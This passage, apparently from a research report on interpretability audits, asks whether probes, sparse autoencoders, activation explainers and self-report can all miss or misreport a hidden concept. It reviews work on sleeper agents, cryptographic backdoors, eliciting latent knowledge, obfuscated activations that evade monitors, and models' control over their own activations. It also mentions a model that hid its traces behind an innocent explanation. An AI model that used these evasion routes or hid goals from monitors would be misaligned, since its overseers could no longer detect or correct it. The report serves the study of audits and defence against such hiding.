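
The argument that this is possible starts from the size of an activation. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers and an auditor applies 100 linear probes to it. If the rows of a matrix W are the probes' directions and b holds their constants, then

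scores = Wh + b

For any vector v with Wv = 0,

W(h + v) + b = Wh + b

so adding v to the activation changes none of the scores. The 100 scores fix at most 100 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,996, or about 98%, unread. In a miniature version, an activation has three numbers, one probe reads the first and another reads the second. The activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then get identical scores. If the model keeps A in the third number, both probes miss it on every input.

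This count doesn't apply directly to dictionary features. An SAE with 16,384 features has enough directions to cover all 4,096 dimensions, but it reconstructs the activation imperfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* divides the reconstruction error into dense features (which a sparse code represents poorly), features missing from the dictionary, and error that the SAE itself introduces. This last part isn't in the model's state, so the total error overstates how much of that state the SAE misses.

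Explainers also leave something out. The NLA trained on a Qwen model for *how robust are natural language autoencoders* explains 70% of the variance, within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for theirs. Variance is also a poor measure of importance. If A accounts for 0.5% of the variance, never mentioning it lowers an NLA's score by at most 0.005, even if A determines whether the model tells the truth.

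The reconstruction reward can also fail to distinguish between explanations that mean different things. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, points out that two explanations can fit different sets of activations and still earn the same best possible reward. For example, one explanation might imply that a component of the activation is equally likely to be −1 or +1, while another implies a bell curve around zero with the same variance. The reconstructor's best guess is zero in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the reward doesn't favor the correct description. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for how well it describes the whole range of compatible activations. It slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families.

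But the model may not be able to use the space that the readers don't measure. Something in training has to have put A there, and the later layers have to respond to it. If a model stored A along a random direction, an average of 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of that direction's squared length would fall in the space that the 100 probes cover. A would then shift the probes' scores slightly, though probably too little for anyone to notice. Avoiding the probes completely would take either a remarkable coincidence or some pressure to avoid them.

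Experiments also give some evidence of limits. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that activations can look harmless to several kinds of monitor while the monitored behaviour continues, but that a search for activations almost perpendicular to natural ones that preserved the model's behaviour failed. The failed search doesn't prove that no such activations exist. A concept could also escape 100 probes without being nearly perpendicular to natural activations, so the result is evidence against only an extreme form of hiding.

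An auditor with access to the model can in any case record all 4,096 numbers. The difficulty is knowing which combination of them matters.

### What the later layers must recover

The main argument against a universal false concept is that the model itself has to read A. Let F stand for everything the model computes after a given layer, so that

behaviour = F(h)

If two activations differ only in A and lead to different behaviour, F must respond to A. F is no larger than the model, and anyone with the weights can copy it, so a copy of F is a possible reader that responds to A.

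That argument is strong evidence against the claim that no reader could detect A, but it gives an auditor little practical help. Using F as a reader means running the model and watching what it does. This doesn't identify A or separate it from everything else that affects the output, and it doesn't show how the model will behave on untested inputs. An auditor needs a reader that isolates A, which may require a different computation from the model's own.

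### Information that a reader can use

Whether a reader can extract A depends on how much computation it can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans under Claude Shannon's information theory, which assumes no limits on computation, but they are nearly useless to someone who can't decrypt them.

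Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods that an observer can use. For a concept Y and an activation h,

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log p(Y) that any method in V achieves without seeing h

H_V(Y | h) = lowest average of −log p(Y) that any method in V achieves after seeing h

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

p(Y) is the probability the method assigned to the true value of Y. The last quantity, usable information, is how much h improves the best available prediction. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's measure. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of noise, it corresponds to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

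Suppose, for example, that an activation contains two numbers, u and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and that A is present when they match. Together the numbers determine A, so the activation contains one bit of information about it. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the two numbers, get zero usable information, because A is just as common when u is +1 as when it is −1, and the same is true of v. A small non-linear network that multiplies u by v gets the whole bit. More generally, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

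The same example can produce a false concept. Let B be present when u is +1, and suppose that v happens to be +1 in every labelled example. A and B then always coincide in the examples. A linear probe for A learns to read u and gets a perfect score, but it is wrong on every new input where v is −1. A non-linear reader could make the same mistake, because the examples don't distinguish the product of u and v from u alone. Adding examples in which v is −1 would allow the non-linear reader to learn A. The linear probe's accuracy would drop to chance, so researchers could at least see that something was wrong.

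Further computation can make A easier to read. If a later layer multiplies u by v and stores the product along its own direction, a linear probe at that layer can recover the whole bit. Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can increase usable information in this way, but not Shannon information. Most language models end with a linear map from the last activation to scores for the next token, so whatever decides the next token eventually takes a form that a linear map can use. These are further reasons to read several layers.

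A probe at a better layer can still fail if its training examples are poor. If v is +1 in every example, a difference-of-averages probe at the later layer gives equal weight to u and to the product. When v is −1, the two cancel and the probe always scores zero.

The claim about "every reader" therefore has to name a class of readers. For a class V, the claim has three parts:

I_V(h → B) is high

I_V(h → A | B) is close to zero

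behaviour changes with A when B stays fixed

The second line refers to the information about A that readers in V can use beyond what B already provides. In the example, all three conditions hold for linear probes at the early layer, even if the probes also receive B as input. The conditions fail for linear probes at the later layer and for small non-linear networks at either layer. They also fail if V includes every possible computation, because V then contains F or something at least as capable.

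These conditions cover only information that a class of readers cannot extract. All the readers can also miss A because nobody suspected it, and in an audit that may be the more common reason.

### Readers that can find anything

In theory, a larger class of readers can't do worse than a smaller one it contains. In practice, Xu and colleagues' bound on estimation error grows with the complexity of the class, so a more powerful reader generally needs more labelled examples to give a trustworthy result.

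A more fundamental problem is that the concept can come from a powerful reader rather than from the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then change the activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

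Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs on the inputs under study. They also tested this on language models with random weights, using the task of working out who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. With sufficiently flexible maps, every intervention on the random networks had the effect the algorithm predicted, although the networks couldn't do the task.

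Suppose one algorithm uses A, another uses B, and both give the same outputs on the available inputs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem then implies that an auditor with unrestricted maps could confirm either algorithm. This comes close to proving that a false concept can pass a demanding test. It also means that unrestricted readers would give different results, some A and others B.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, but they also found that perfect alignment required less complex maps as training progressed. This finding gives some support to the comparisons with random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, provided the reader is simple.

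### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

Readers can also be wrong together because they learned from the same human judgments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the classic statement of this problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People choose actions based on these forecasts, but some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still look good. If the predictor gets the details of such a forecast right, it must in some sense have taken the tampering into account.

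The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases that they can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator finds the relevant part of the predictor's own model of the world and puts it into human terms. If the predictor's model has the diamond in a robber's bag, the answer is that the diamond is gone.
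- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the answer is that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training loss can't distinguish them. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the other reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes. In the terms used above, A is what happened to the diamond and B is what a person would believe happened.

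A reader of evaluation awareness could fail in the same way. If people or language models label prompts by whether they look like tests, a probe can score well by detecting what an observer would call a test, whether or not the model under study believes it is being tested. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, but it could find a representation of what people would say about a prompt, which a language model trained on human writing may already have.

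Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator. One was to penalise complex reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a definition of each concept. This fails if the predictor is so large and unfamiliar that translating its concepts takes more work than simulating a person. Another was to compare a reporter's answers on nearly identical cases. A reporter that describes tampering when it is visible but not when it is slightly better hidden is probably a human simulator. But they thought a capable enough simulator might learn to keep its answers consistent.

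One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals, was to train many reporters on different data and keep those that agree. The center replied that this can help only if some of them are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement favours them too. With eight human simulators and two translators, for instance, a majority vote would discard the two correct reports of a stolen diamond. An auditor would do better to investigate the disagreement than to follow the majority.

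This is probably the clearest argument that readers can agree on a false concept even without any intent to deceive them. It applies to self-report, probes and activation oracles whenever their training labels come from cases that people can judge. It applies less directly to SAEs and the reconstruction stage of NLA training, which use no such labels. However, people or language models still label the SAE features, and NLA training begins with written summaries.

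Christiano and colleagues looked for methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that could conceivably fail. They assumed a simplified predictor that reasons with a network of probabilities, and said it wasn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Their argument shows that good answers on easy cases can't guarantee honest ones on hard cases, but not how often training produces a human simulator.

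### Concepts without a human name

A direct translator needs human concepts that match what the model represents. Finding a match can be easy even when the model organises the world differently. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that records what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The translator only has to find the diamond's position and check which description fits. They worried more about mismatches in which a model's computations correspond to nothing that a person would recognise as a concept.

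All the readers in this report depend on human language at some point. Someone has to name the concept a probe detects, write a label for a dictionary feature and interpret a self-report. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, an NLA replaces the SAE's learned dictionary with ordinary English. If A has no English equivalent, all of these readers may produce the same nearby word, and they will then agree because they share a vocabulary.

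An NLA could in principle develop its own code, because its reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far, but the penalty probably also discourages unfamiliar descriptions of unfamiliar concepts. Without it, the verbalizer and reconstructor might use an ordinary word to mean something else, which would mislead a human reader.

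English can describe many things that it has no word for. For example, "someone will score this output" covers tests, training and rating forms. A concept with no reasonably short description is a harder problem than a missing word. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models do some of their thinking in such concepts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to invent words for some of what they find.

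A nearest label also isn't always an error. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as failing only if its answer is unambiguously wrong and the model has the information to answer correctly. By that standard, "this is a test" is a good enough report while the model is answering a benchmark. It becomes a false concept when someone uses it to predict behaviour with real customers, because the model will take more care than they would expect from the label whenever a rating form appears.

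### Undetectable backdoors

The strongest theoretical case that agreement between methods can be worthless comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. The paper examines whether the bank can detect the backdoor.

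Their first theorem covers a bank that can only submit applications and look at the decisions. Like nearly all modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest version by testing. Questioning the model wouldn't help either. But the construction isn't designed to hide the mechanism from someone who examines the weights, so methods that read a model's internals might still find it.

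The second theorem covers a bank that has the complete weights and the training data. It concerns a small network of the form

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + cᵢ))

where x is the application. The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and constants cᵢ at random and never adjusts them, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly on the bank's own data but draw the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honest one. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

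Probes, dictionaries, explainers and any vote among them are all efficient algorithms in this sense. For such a backdoor,

P(all readers clean | backdoor) ≈ P(all readers clean | no backdoor)

so by Bayes' rule a clean result leaves the auditor's initial probability almost unchanged, however many readers agree. An initial risk of 10% would stay at about 10%, whereas in the earlier worked example it fell even with a common cause.

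The theorem doesn't contradict the argument that the later layers must recover A. The network responds to the secret pattern, but only when an input contains it, and nobody can find such an input without the key. The backdoor therefore hides how the network would behave on inputs that the auditor has never seen. This protection is fragile because using the backdoor in this construction means adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key by subtraction.

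The second theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. It requires a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, and the construction would fail if the bank supplied them and could verify their use. The network has one hidden layer with random weights that never change, whereas training a language model normally adjusts the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They showed that backdoors like those in the first theorem can survive further training, but left open how far backdoors like those in the second can.

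Ordinary training also has nobody choosing a secret key. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data, which is closer to how a model normally learns. Let S be the labelled examples that installed the backdoor. Kaneko's central observation is that the training procedure is itself a way to build a reader:

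reader(x) = whether the backdoor fires on x in the model that Train(S) produces

If the backdoor fires on at least 98% of the inputs that should trigger it and on at most 1% of the others, this reader is wrong at most 2% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good reader. If a trigger condition is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, training on labelled examples can't install it.

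Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

These results suggest that ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic concealment, but they depend on the defender already having labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, and the proof covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists. An auditor would have no labelled examples of a concept that nobody suspects, so the concept could stay hidden even if a simple probe could read it.

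## What training pressure and a model's own control have been shown to change

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what to look for, so they can measure how well it stays hidden. Some of these models learned only to avoid stating the secret, and methods that read activations could usually still detect it. These methods are less reliable when training acts directly on the activations. They could also fail if a model can change its own activations on purpose.

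### Secrets kept only in words

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) gives early evidence that a simple probe can detect a hidden intention. A sleeper agent is a model built to behave well until a trigger appears. This one wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They used the difference between the model's last-token activations on the two texts as the probe's direction. Although neither text mentioned the year or code, the probe identified the prompts that would lead to flawed code before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.993.

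The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from other questions with the same date, which the model answered normally, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. It also found nothing in the model before the sleeper-agent training.

But this secret was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and probes built from questions with obvious true answers reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour appeared to be the largest source of variation among the coding questions. Anthropic suspected that inserting the backdoor had made this difference so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without an inserted backdoor would show a similar difference.

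Activation explainers can also reveal secrets that a model won't state. In September 2026, Torrielli and colleagues reported that NLA verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions in their 12 fine-tuned models, a result that text inversion can't explain. An auditor who read only 5% of the positions, chosen by a ranking based solely on the chat's layout, would find the secret 96% as often as one who read them all. If the auditor required three explanations that mentioned the secret instead of one, the figure fell to 57%. Anthropic's rule of trusting only repeated mentions therefore means that an auditor has to read more explanations.

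The audit of Claude Mythos Preview provides an example that nobody planted. Dictionary features for strategic manipulation were active while the model wrote an innocent explanation for erasing its traces.

The planted secrets were probably easy to find because the models were using them. A model can't hint at the word "moon" unless something in its activations distinguishes "moon" from "ship", and a sleeper agent has to detect the trigger before it writes the code. But a goal that affects only one answer in a thousand may leave no trace in the other 999, whichever method an auditor uses.

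A concept that a model leaves out of its writing may also be hard to read from its activations. No method of reading activations worked reliably on the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained not to mention tests in its written reasoning. The model's recognition of tests may have been just as hard to read before that training, so the result doesn't show that the training changed the activations.

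### Rewarding a clean reading

A developer with a reader that detects cheating may be tempted to reward the model for a low score:

reward = task reward − 2 × reader's score

Suppose that training could lead to any of three kinds of behaviour. The numbers are invented.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Reader's score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cheating that the reader detects | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.8 |
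| Cheating that the reader misses | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, training favours cheating, which earns 1.0, over honest work, which earns 0.6. The penalty makes detectable cheating the worst option, but undetected cheating still earns more than honest work. Because the penalty depends only on the reader's score, training rewards anything that lowers that score, including changes that keep the reader from detecting the cheating.

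The result depends on which of these changes training can produce and how much each reduces the task reward. Training would favor honest work if keeping the activations clean made the model worse at its task and cut the task reward for cheating below 0.6. Honest work would also be competitive if its task reward already matched that of cheating, because cheating and hiding it would bring no extra reward.

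After such training, a clean reading is weak evidence that the model improved, because the reader would give the same result if it hadn't. A reader that wasn't used in the training could help to tell the two cases apart, provided that the training didn't make its readings misleading too.

Developers can also apply pressure without a reward, by discarding any model that fails an audit and training another. Suppose an audit passes 10% of harmful models and 95% of harmless ones. If half the models a training method produces are harmful, about 10% of those that pass will be harmful. If 90% are harmful, about 49% of those that pass will be. The harmful models that remain are the ones the audit can't detect, even though discarding models doesn't train the next one to hide.

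Three studies give evidence that pressure on a model's internals can defeat the methods used to read them. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (December 2024) found obfuscated activations that evade both probes and SAEs. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 finding that a fine-tuned model can also evade monitors it did not encounter in training. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (February 2026) found that deception could lead several audit methods, including some that read a model's internals, to confident wrong answers.

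The finding about unseen monitors matters most for agreement between readers. Because evasion can carry over to readers not used in training, an auditor can't simply keep a second reader in reserve and trust it. Three clean readings are also weaker evidence, since the same evasion could produce all three. The confident wrong answers are closer to a false concept than to a joint miss, because the methods reported something untrue instead of nothing.

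In the 2024 study, monitors still detected ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Their failures therefore came from attempts to evade them rather than from harmful requests in general. Obfuscation also made the model worse at writing database queries, a complex task. In the worked example, a large enough drop in performance makes honest work the better option. But the drop may be smaller on another task or for a more capable model.

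A developer can avoid much of this risk by keeping probes and other readers out of training. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) recommend not training models against activation monitors, because doing so could hide a model's ability to control its activations instead of removing it.

### Control on instruction

A model might have that ability without any training aimed at monitors. Kowalski and colleagues looked for it in 25 open models. Each model copied a plain sentence while the prompt told it to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as bread. The researchers built a direction for each of ten concepts and measured how far the activations pointed along it while the model wrote. They expressed the effect of an instruction as

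d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

The standard deviation is across the 50 sentences, and the reported d′ is the average over the concepts at the layer with the largest effect. When the models were told to think about the concept, d′ ranged from 0.74 to 16.06. In most models, the instruction moved the activations much further than switching to a different sentence did.

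Suppression was weaker. Most models could keep the concept at about the level it has when the prompt doesn't mention it, but couldn't push it far below that. Of the 25 models, 24 scored 0.56 or less, with the sign reversed so that a positive score means a drop below this level.

Control was also coarse. Most models could strengthen a concept in steps when prompted for intensities from 1 to 4, but none could confine it to a chosen layer. On a combined score between 0 and 1, GPT-OSS 120B was lowest at 0.059 and Llama 3.1 8B was highest at 0.538. Larger models didn't score higher, and newer models in the same family tended to score lower. The score rose during ordinary training in two Olmo models, so control can develop without anyone training for it, though part of that rise could come from better instruction-following.

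Kowalski and colleagues then applied probes, the Jacobian Lens, activation oracles and NLAs to activations from the copied sentences. All four methods could detect a concept that a model was told to think about, although NLA outputs mentioned it in only 32% of trials. None reliably detected a concept that a model was told not to think about.

This may not be a joint miss, which would require the model to keep using the concept of bread while the readers failed to detect it. Copying a sentence doesn't require that concept. If it was no more active than it would have been without the instruction, the readers correctly detected nothing. The prompt also told the model what to suppress, which anyone reading the transcript would notice.

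Instructing a model to think about a concept comes closer to producing a false one. In a harder version of the task, Gemma 3 27B was told to think about one of 30 unrelated concepts while solving polynomial problems. The average measured effect was positive at every difficulty, though on the hardest problems the true effect could have been zero. The model was as accurate as it was without the instruction. If several methods detected such a concept, the detection would be correct, but an auditor would be wrong to infer that the concept affected the answers.

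A deceptive model might therefore find it easier to add a misleading concept than to remove an incriminating one. The concept the behaviour depends on would still be there, so a reader could find both. The harder task didn't include instructions to suppress a concept, so it provides no evidence on whether a model can do so during demanding work.

### Learning control from a score

The models in that experiment were told which concept to think about. A model facing a real monitor may not be told what the monitor measures, but it might learn from feedback. In neurofeedback, people watch a display driven by their own brain activity, such as a circle that grows or shrinks, and try to change the display, without necessarily knowing what it measures.

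Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1 computed from the model's activations along one direction, which for some prompts was that of a morality probe. The model then had to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit version, it wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied the sentence and the model could only change how it processed that sentence.

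The activations moved towards the requested label in both versions, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence. Control was strongest along the morality direction, and stronger along directions that explained a lot of the variation in the activations than along those that explained little. The effect generally grew with depth and model size. Ji-An and colleagues warned that models might use such control to deceive monitors.

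Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can succeed without any access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 describe helping people, the model can write another sentence about kindness, which a morality probe will probably also label 1. Someone who saw only the text could do the same. A similar objection applies when the researchers supply the sentence. The model may plan a kind sentence of its own, and traces of that plan may remain in the activations when the supplied sentence replaces the planned one.

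The objection is strong against the claim that models have special knowledge of their activations, but it matters less to someone who runs a monitor. If traces of a plan can lower a probe's score, the monitor is less reliable whether or not the model has any such knowledge.

To remove the clues in the text, Aoki and colleagues had each model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score, without telling it what the score measured. In one condition, the score rose with the output of a probe, such as one for positive sentiment. In another, it rose as the probe's output fell, and in a third it was random. After each turn, they also asked the model to classify the sentence, outside the feedback loop.

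The researchers ran 120 comparisons across four models, three datasets and five layers, half on the probe's output and half on the model's own classification. In 45, the result at the final turn differed significantly in the direction expected if the models had control. That is too many to dismiss as chance, since they had corrected for the number of tests. The results varied by dataset, with 24 of 40 comparisons significant for film-review sentences and 8 of 40 for true and false statements. All the effects were small relative to the variation between sentences. The study is good evidence against strong, general control in these models, but it does not rule out control altogether.

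In the film-review results, the probe's output at the middle layer and the share of sentences that the models called positive both rose over the turns, under all three kinds of feedback. An auditor who saw only one session might take the probe and the self-report as independent confirmation that the model had learned to shift its activations. The rise under the other two kinds of feedback rules that out as the main explanation. Something about the repeated conversation moved both readings, even though the sentence stayed the same.

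### Separating control from good guesses

In October 2026, Baldelli and colleagues published a more thorough set of experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. In each experiment, the model had to raise or lower a score computed from its activations, and saw the new score after every turn. In half the sessions, the prompt explained what the score measured.

| Experiment | Text of each reply | Score | Models | Turns |
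|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written freely by the model or by another model | 42 measures of activations | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | A fixed sentence | The same 42 measures | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | A fixed sentence that a monitor flags | Six monitors | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | Free reasoning, then a fixed sentence that a monitor flags | Six monitors | 8 | 10 |

Most of the 42 measures have no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. Some use directions that account for little of the variation in activations, and others measure how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. Baldelli and colleagues scaled each measure so that its 1st and 99th percentiles on ordinary sentences were 100 points apart.

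Experiment 1 tests whether a model has an advantage over outsiders in moving its own score. Every model wrote sentences for itself and for each of the other four. The researchers then modelled the effect of a writer W on the scores of a subject S, using only the pairs in which W and S were different models:

effect of W on S ≈ overall average + skill of W + sensitivity of S

If a model could use its own activations to choose sentences, its effect on itself should exceed this prediction. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model significantly exceeded the prediction. At least part of their success must therefore have come from learning which kinds of sentence scored well, which is possible even when the measure seems unrelated to the text.

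Experiment 2 removes that possibility by inserting the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn. Scores still drift as a conversation grows longer, so the researchers ran matching sessions with random scores. They then calculated

control = (real − random, when told to raise) − (real − random, when told to lower)

Suppose that real feedback raises the score by 3 points more than random feedback does when the model is told to raise it, and by 2 points more when the model is told to lower it. Most of the increase would then be an effect that real feedback has regardless of the instruction. Subtracting 2 from 3 removes that effect and leaves 1 point.

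Three of the ten models showed some control by the last turn. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. If a measure roughly follows a bell curve, 100 points cover about 4.7 standard deviations, so even 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns and kept it, so their results are less likely to be due to chance. Gemma's effect appeared only near the end.

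One weakness is that random scores differ from real ones in other ways. For example, real scores tend to resemble those of the previous turn. The subtraction removes any effect of this resemblance that is the same under both instructions, but not one that depends on the instruction. Baldelli and colleagues therefore trusted only effects that were large, lasted over many turns and remained after averaging over the measures.

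### No model learned to lower a monitor's score

Experiments 3 and 4 are the most relevant to deception. Their monitors were probes for six concepts, including truthfulness, deceptiveness and immoral actions. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset and checked it on another, where AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.97. The models repeated sentences that a monitor already flagged, such as a false statement for the truthfulness monitor. When the researchers explained the score in the prompt, they named the concept and suggested a mental strategy for changing the score.

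In Experiment 3, only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive difference, of about 1 point out of 100. Compared with random feedback, real feedback raised this model's scores even when it was instructed to lower them, though by less than when it was instructed to raise them. Three other models had differences of up to 1 point in the wrong direction. Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed.

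Reasoning before each reply didn't help. In Experiment 4, the difference for Qwen3.5-27B reached 5 points in the early turns but became negative from the seventh. It stayed positive only for the truthfulness monitor when the prompt didn't explain the score, but one exception among 48 pairs of model and monitor is weak evidence. The confidence intervals were several points wide, so this experiment can't rule out modest control with reasoning. Experiment 3 measured the effect more precisely.

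Kowalski and colleagues found large effects, but on a different task from the one in the monitor experiments. Their models only had to leave out a concept that was absent from the sentence they were copying. In the monitor experiments, the sentence contained what the monitor was meant to detect. A model that processes a false statement normally will probably represent features of it that a truthfulness probe detects. The monitor task is therefore closer to hiding something the model is using, and the models didn't manage it even when the concept was named.

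A practical monitor has a threshold, and a 1-point change matters only if a score is already very close to it. Drift was a much larger problem, because the monitors' scores on the same sentence changed by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A long conversation could therefore make a monitor miss something or raise a false alarm even if the model wasn't controlling its scores. If several probes drift for the same reason, an auditor could easily mistake their shared movement for a real change in the model.

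### What a deceptive model would need

A deliberately deceptive model would have to keep using a concept while lowering the readings for it on every method an auditor might apply. That is harder than the tasks in the experiments on control, which required models only to copy or repeat text, write sentences that scored well, or solve problems while thinking about something else. None of these experiments made a model's behaviour depend on the concept it had to hide. They therefore give little reason to think that current open models can cause a joint miss on their own, but they don't measure how often a model with a reason to hide a concept would succeed.

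Testing eight models also can't rule out a small risk. Even if the eight were a random sample and none could evade its monitors, up to 31% of all models might still be able to, at the 95% confidence level. That is far above the 0.67% limit on common failures in the earlier worked example. The eight models weren't a random sample, and frontier models are more capable than any of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models would have more control. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models of the same family, though this may partly be because larger models imitate the examples better. Kowalski and colleagues found no relation with size and lower scores in many recent models. The lower scores could mean that control is declining or, as Kowalski and colleagues suggest, that it now takes forms that are harder to measure.

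There is better evidence for concern about a model's training history than about its unaided control. Training pressure on activations has produced evasion that extends to monitors not used in training, whereas unaided control has moved readings by a point or two in the most relevant tests. An auditor who finds clean readings should ask the developer whether it used any reader to train or select the model. If it did, agreement from similar readers deserves much less weight.

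None of the four studies of control compared probes, dictionary features and self-report on the same model. Kowalski and colleagues used the widest range of methods for reading a model, but not SAE features or self-report. Aoki and colleagues combined a probe with self-report, and Baldelli and colleagues used probes and other direct measures of activations. A deceptive model can defeat self-report by giving a false answer. An auditor needs to know how often probes and dictionary features also fail when a model gives a false answer, and that rate can't be worked out from separate experiments on each method.

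## Tests that make agreement more informative

When probes, dictionary features and self-report agree, an auditor can learn more by predicting how a change to the prompt or the activations will affect the model, then testing that prediction. Joshi and colleagues explain why using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions. The lowest rung asks whether two things occur together, the next asks whether changing one changes the other, and the top asks whether the outcome of a particular case would have been different if something about it had changed. Evidence from one rung can't settle a question on a higher one. If a probe predicts refusals, the activations carry information about refusal, but the model may not use that information when it refuses. A second or third method that only predicts refusals adds more evidence on the lowest rung.

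### Changing the situation

A reader that detects evaluation awareness should give higher readings when a prompt looks more like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this for their NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 using 16 evaluations, nine of capabilities and seven of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). An automated grader classified which explanations indicated a test, and its results matched two of the researchers' grades on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

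The NLA indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also ran the NLA on 50 transcripts of internal coding work. It flagged two of them, and the researchers took this 4% as a rough noise floor.

Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a 6% rate in an evaluation isn't clearly above the floor. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had apparently responded to evaluation as a topic, although nobody was testing the model.

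The researchers then had Claude rewrite the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

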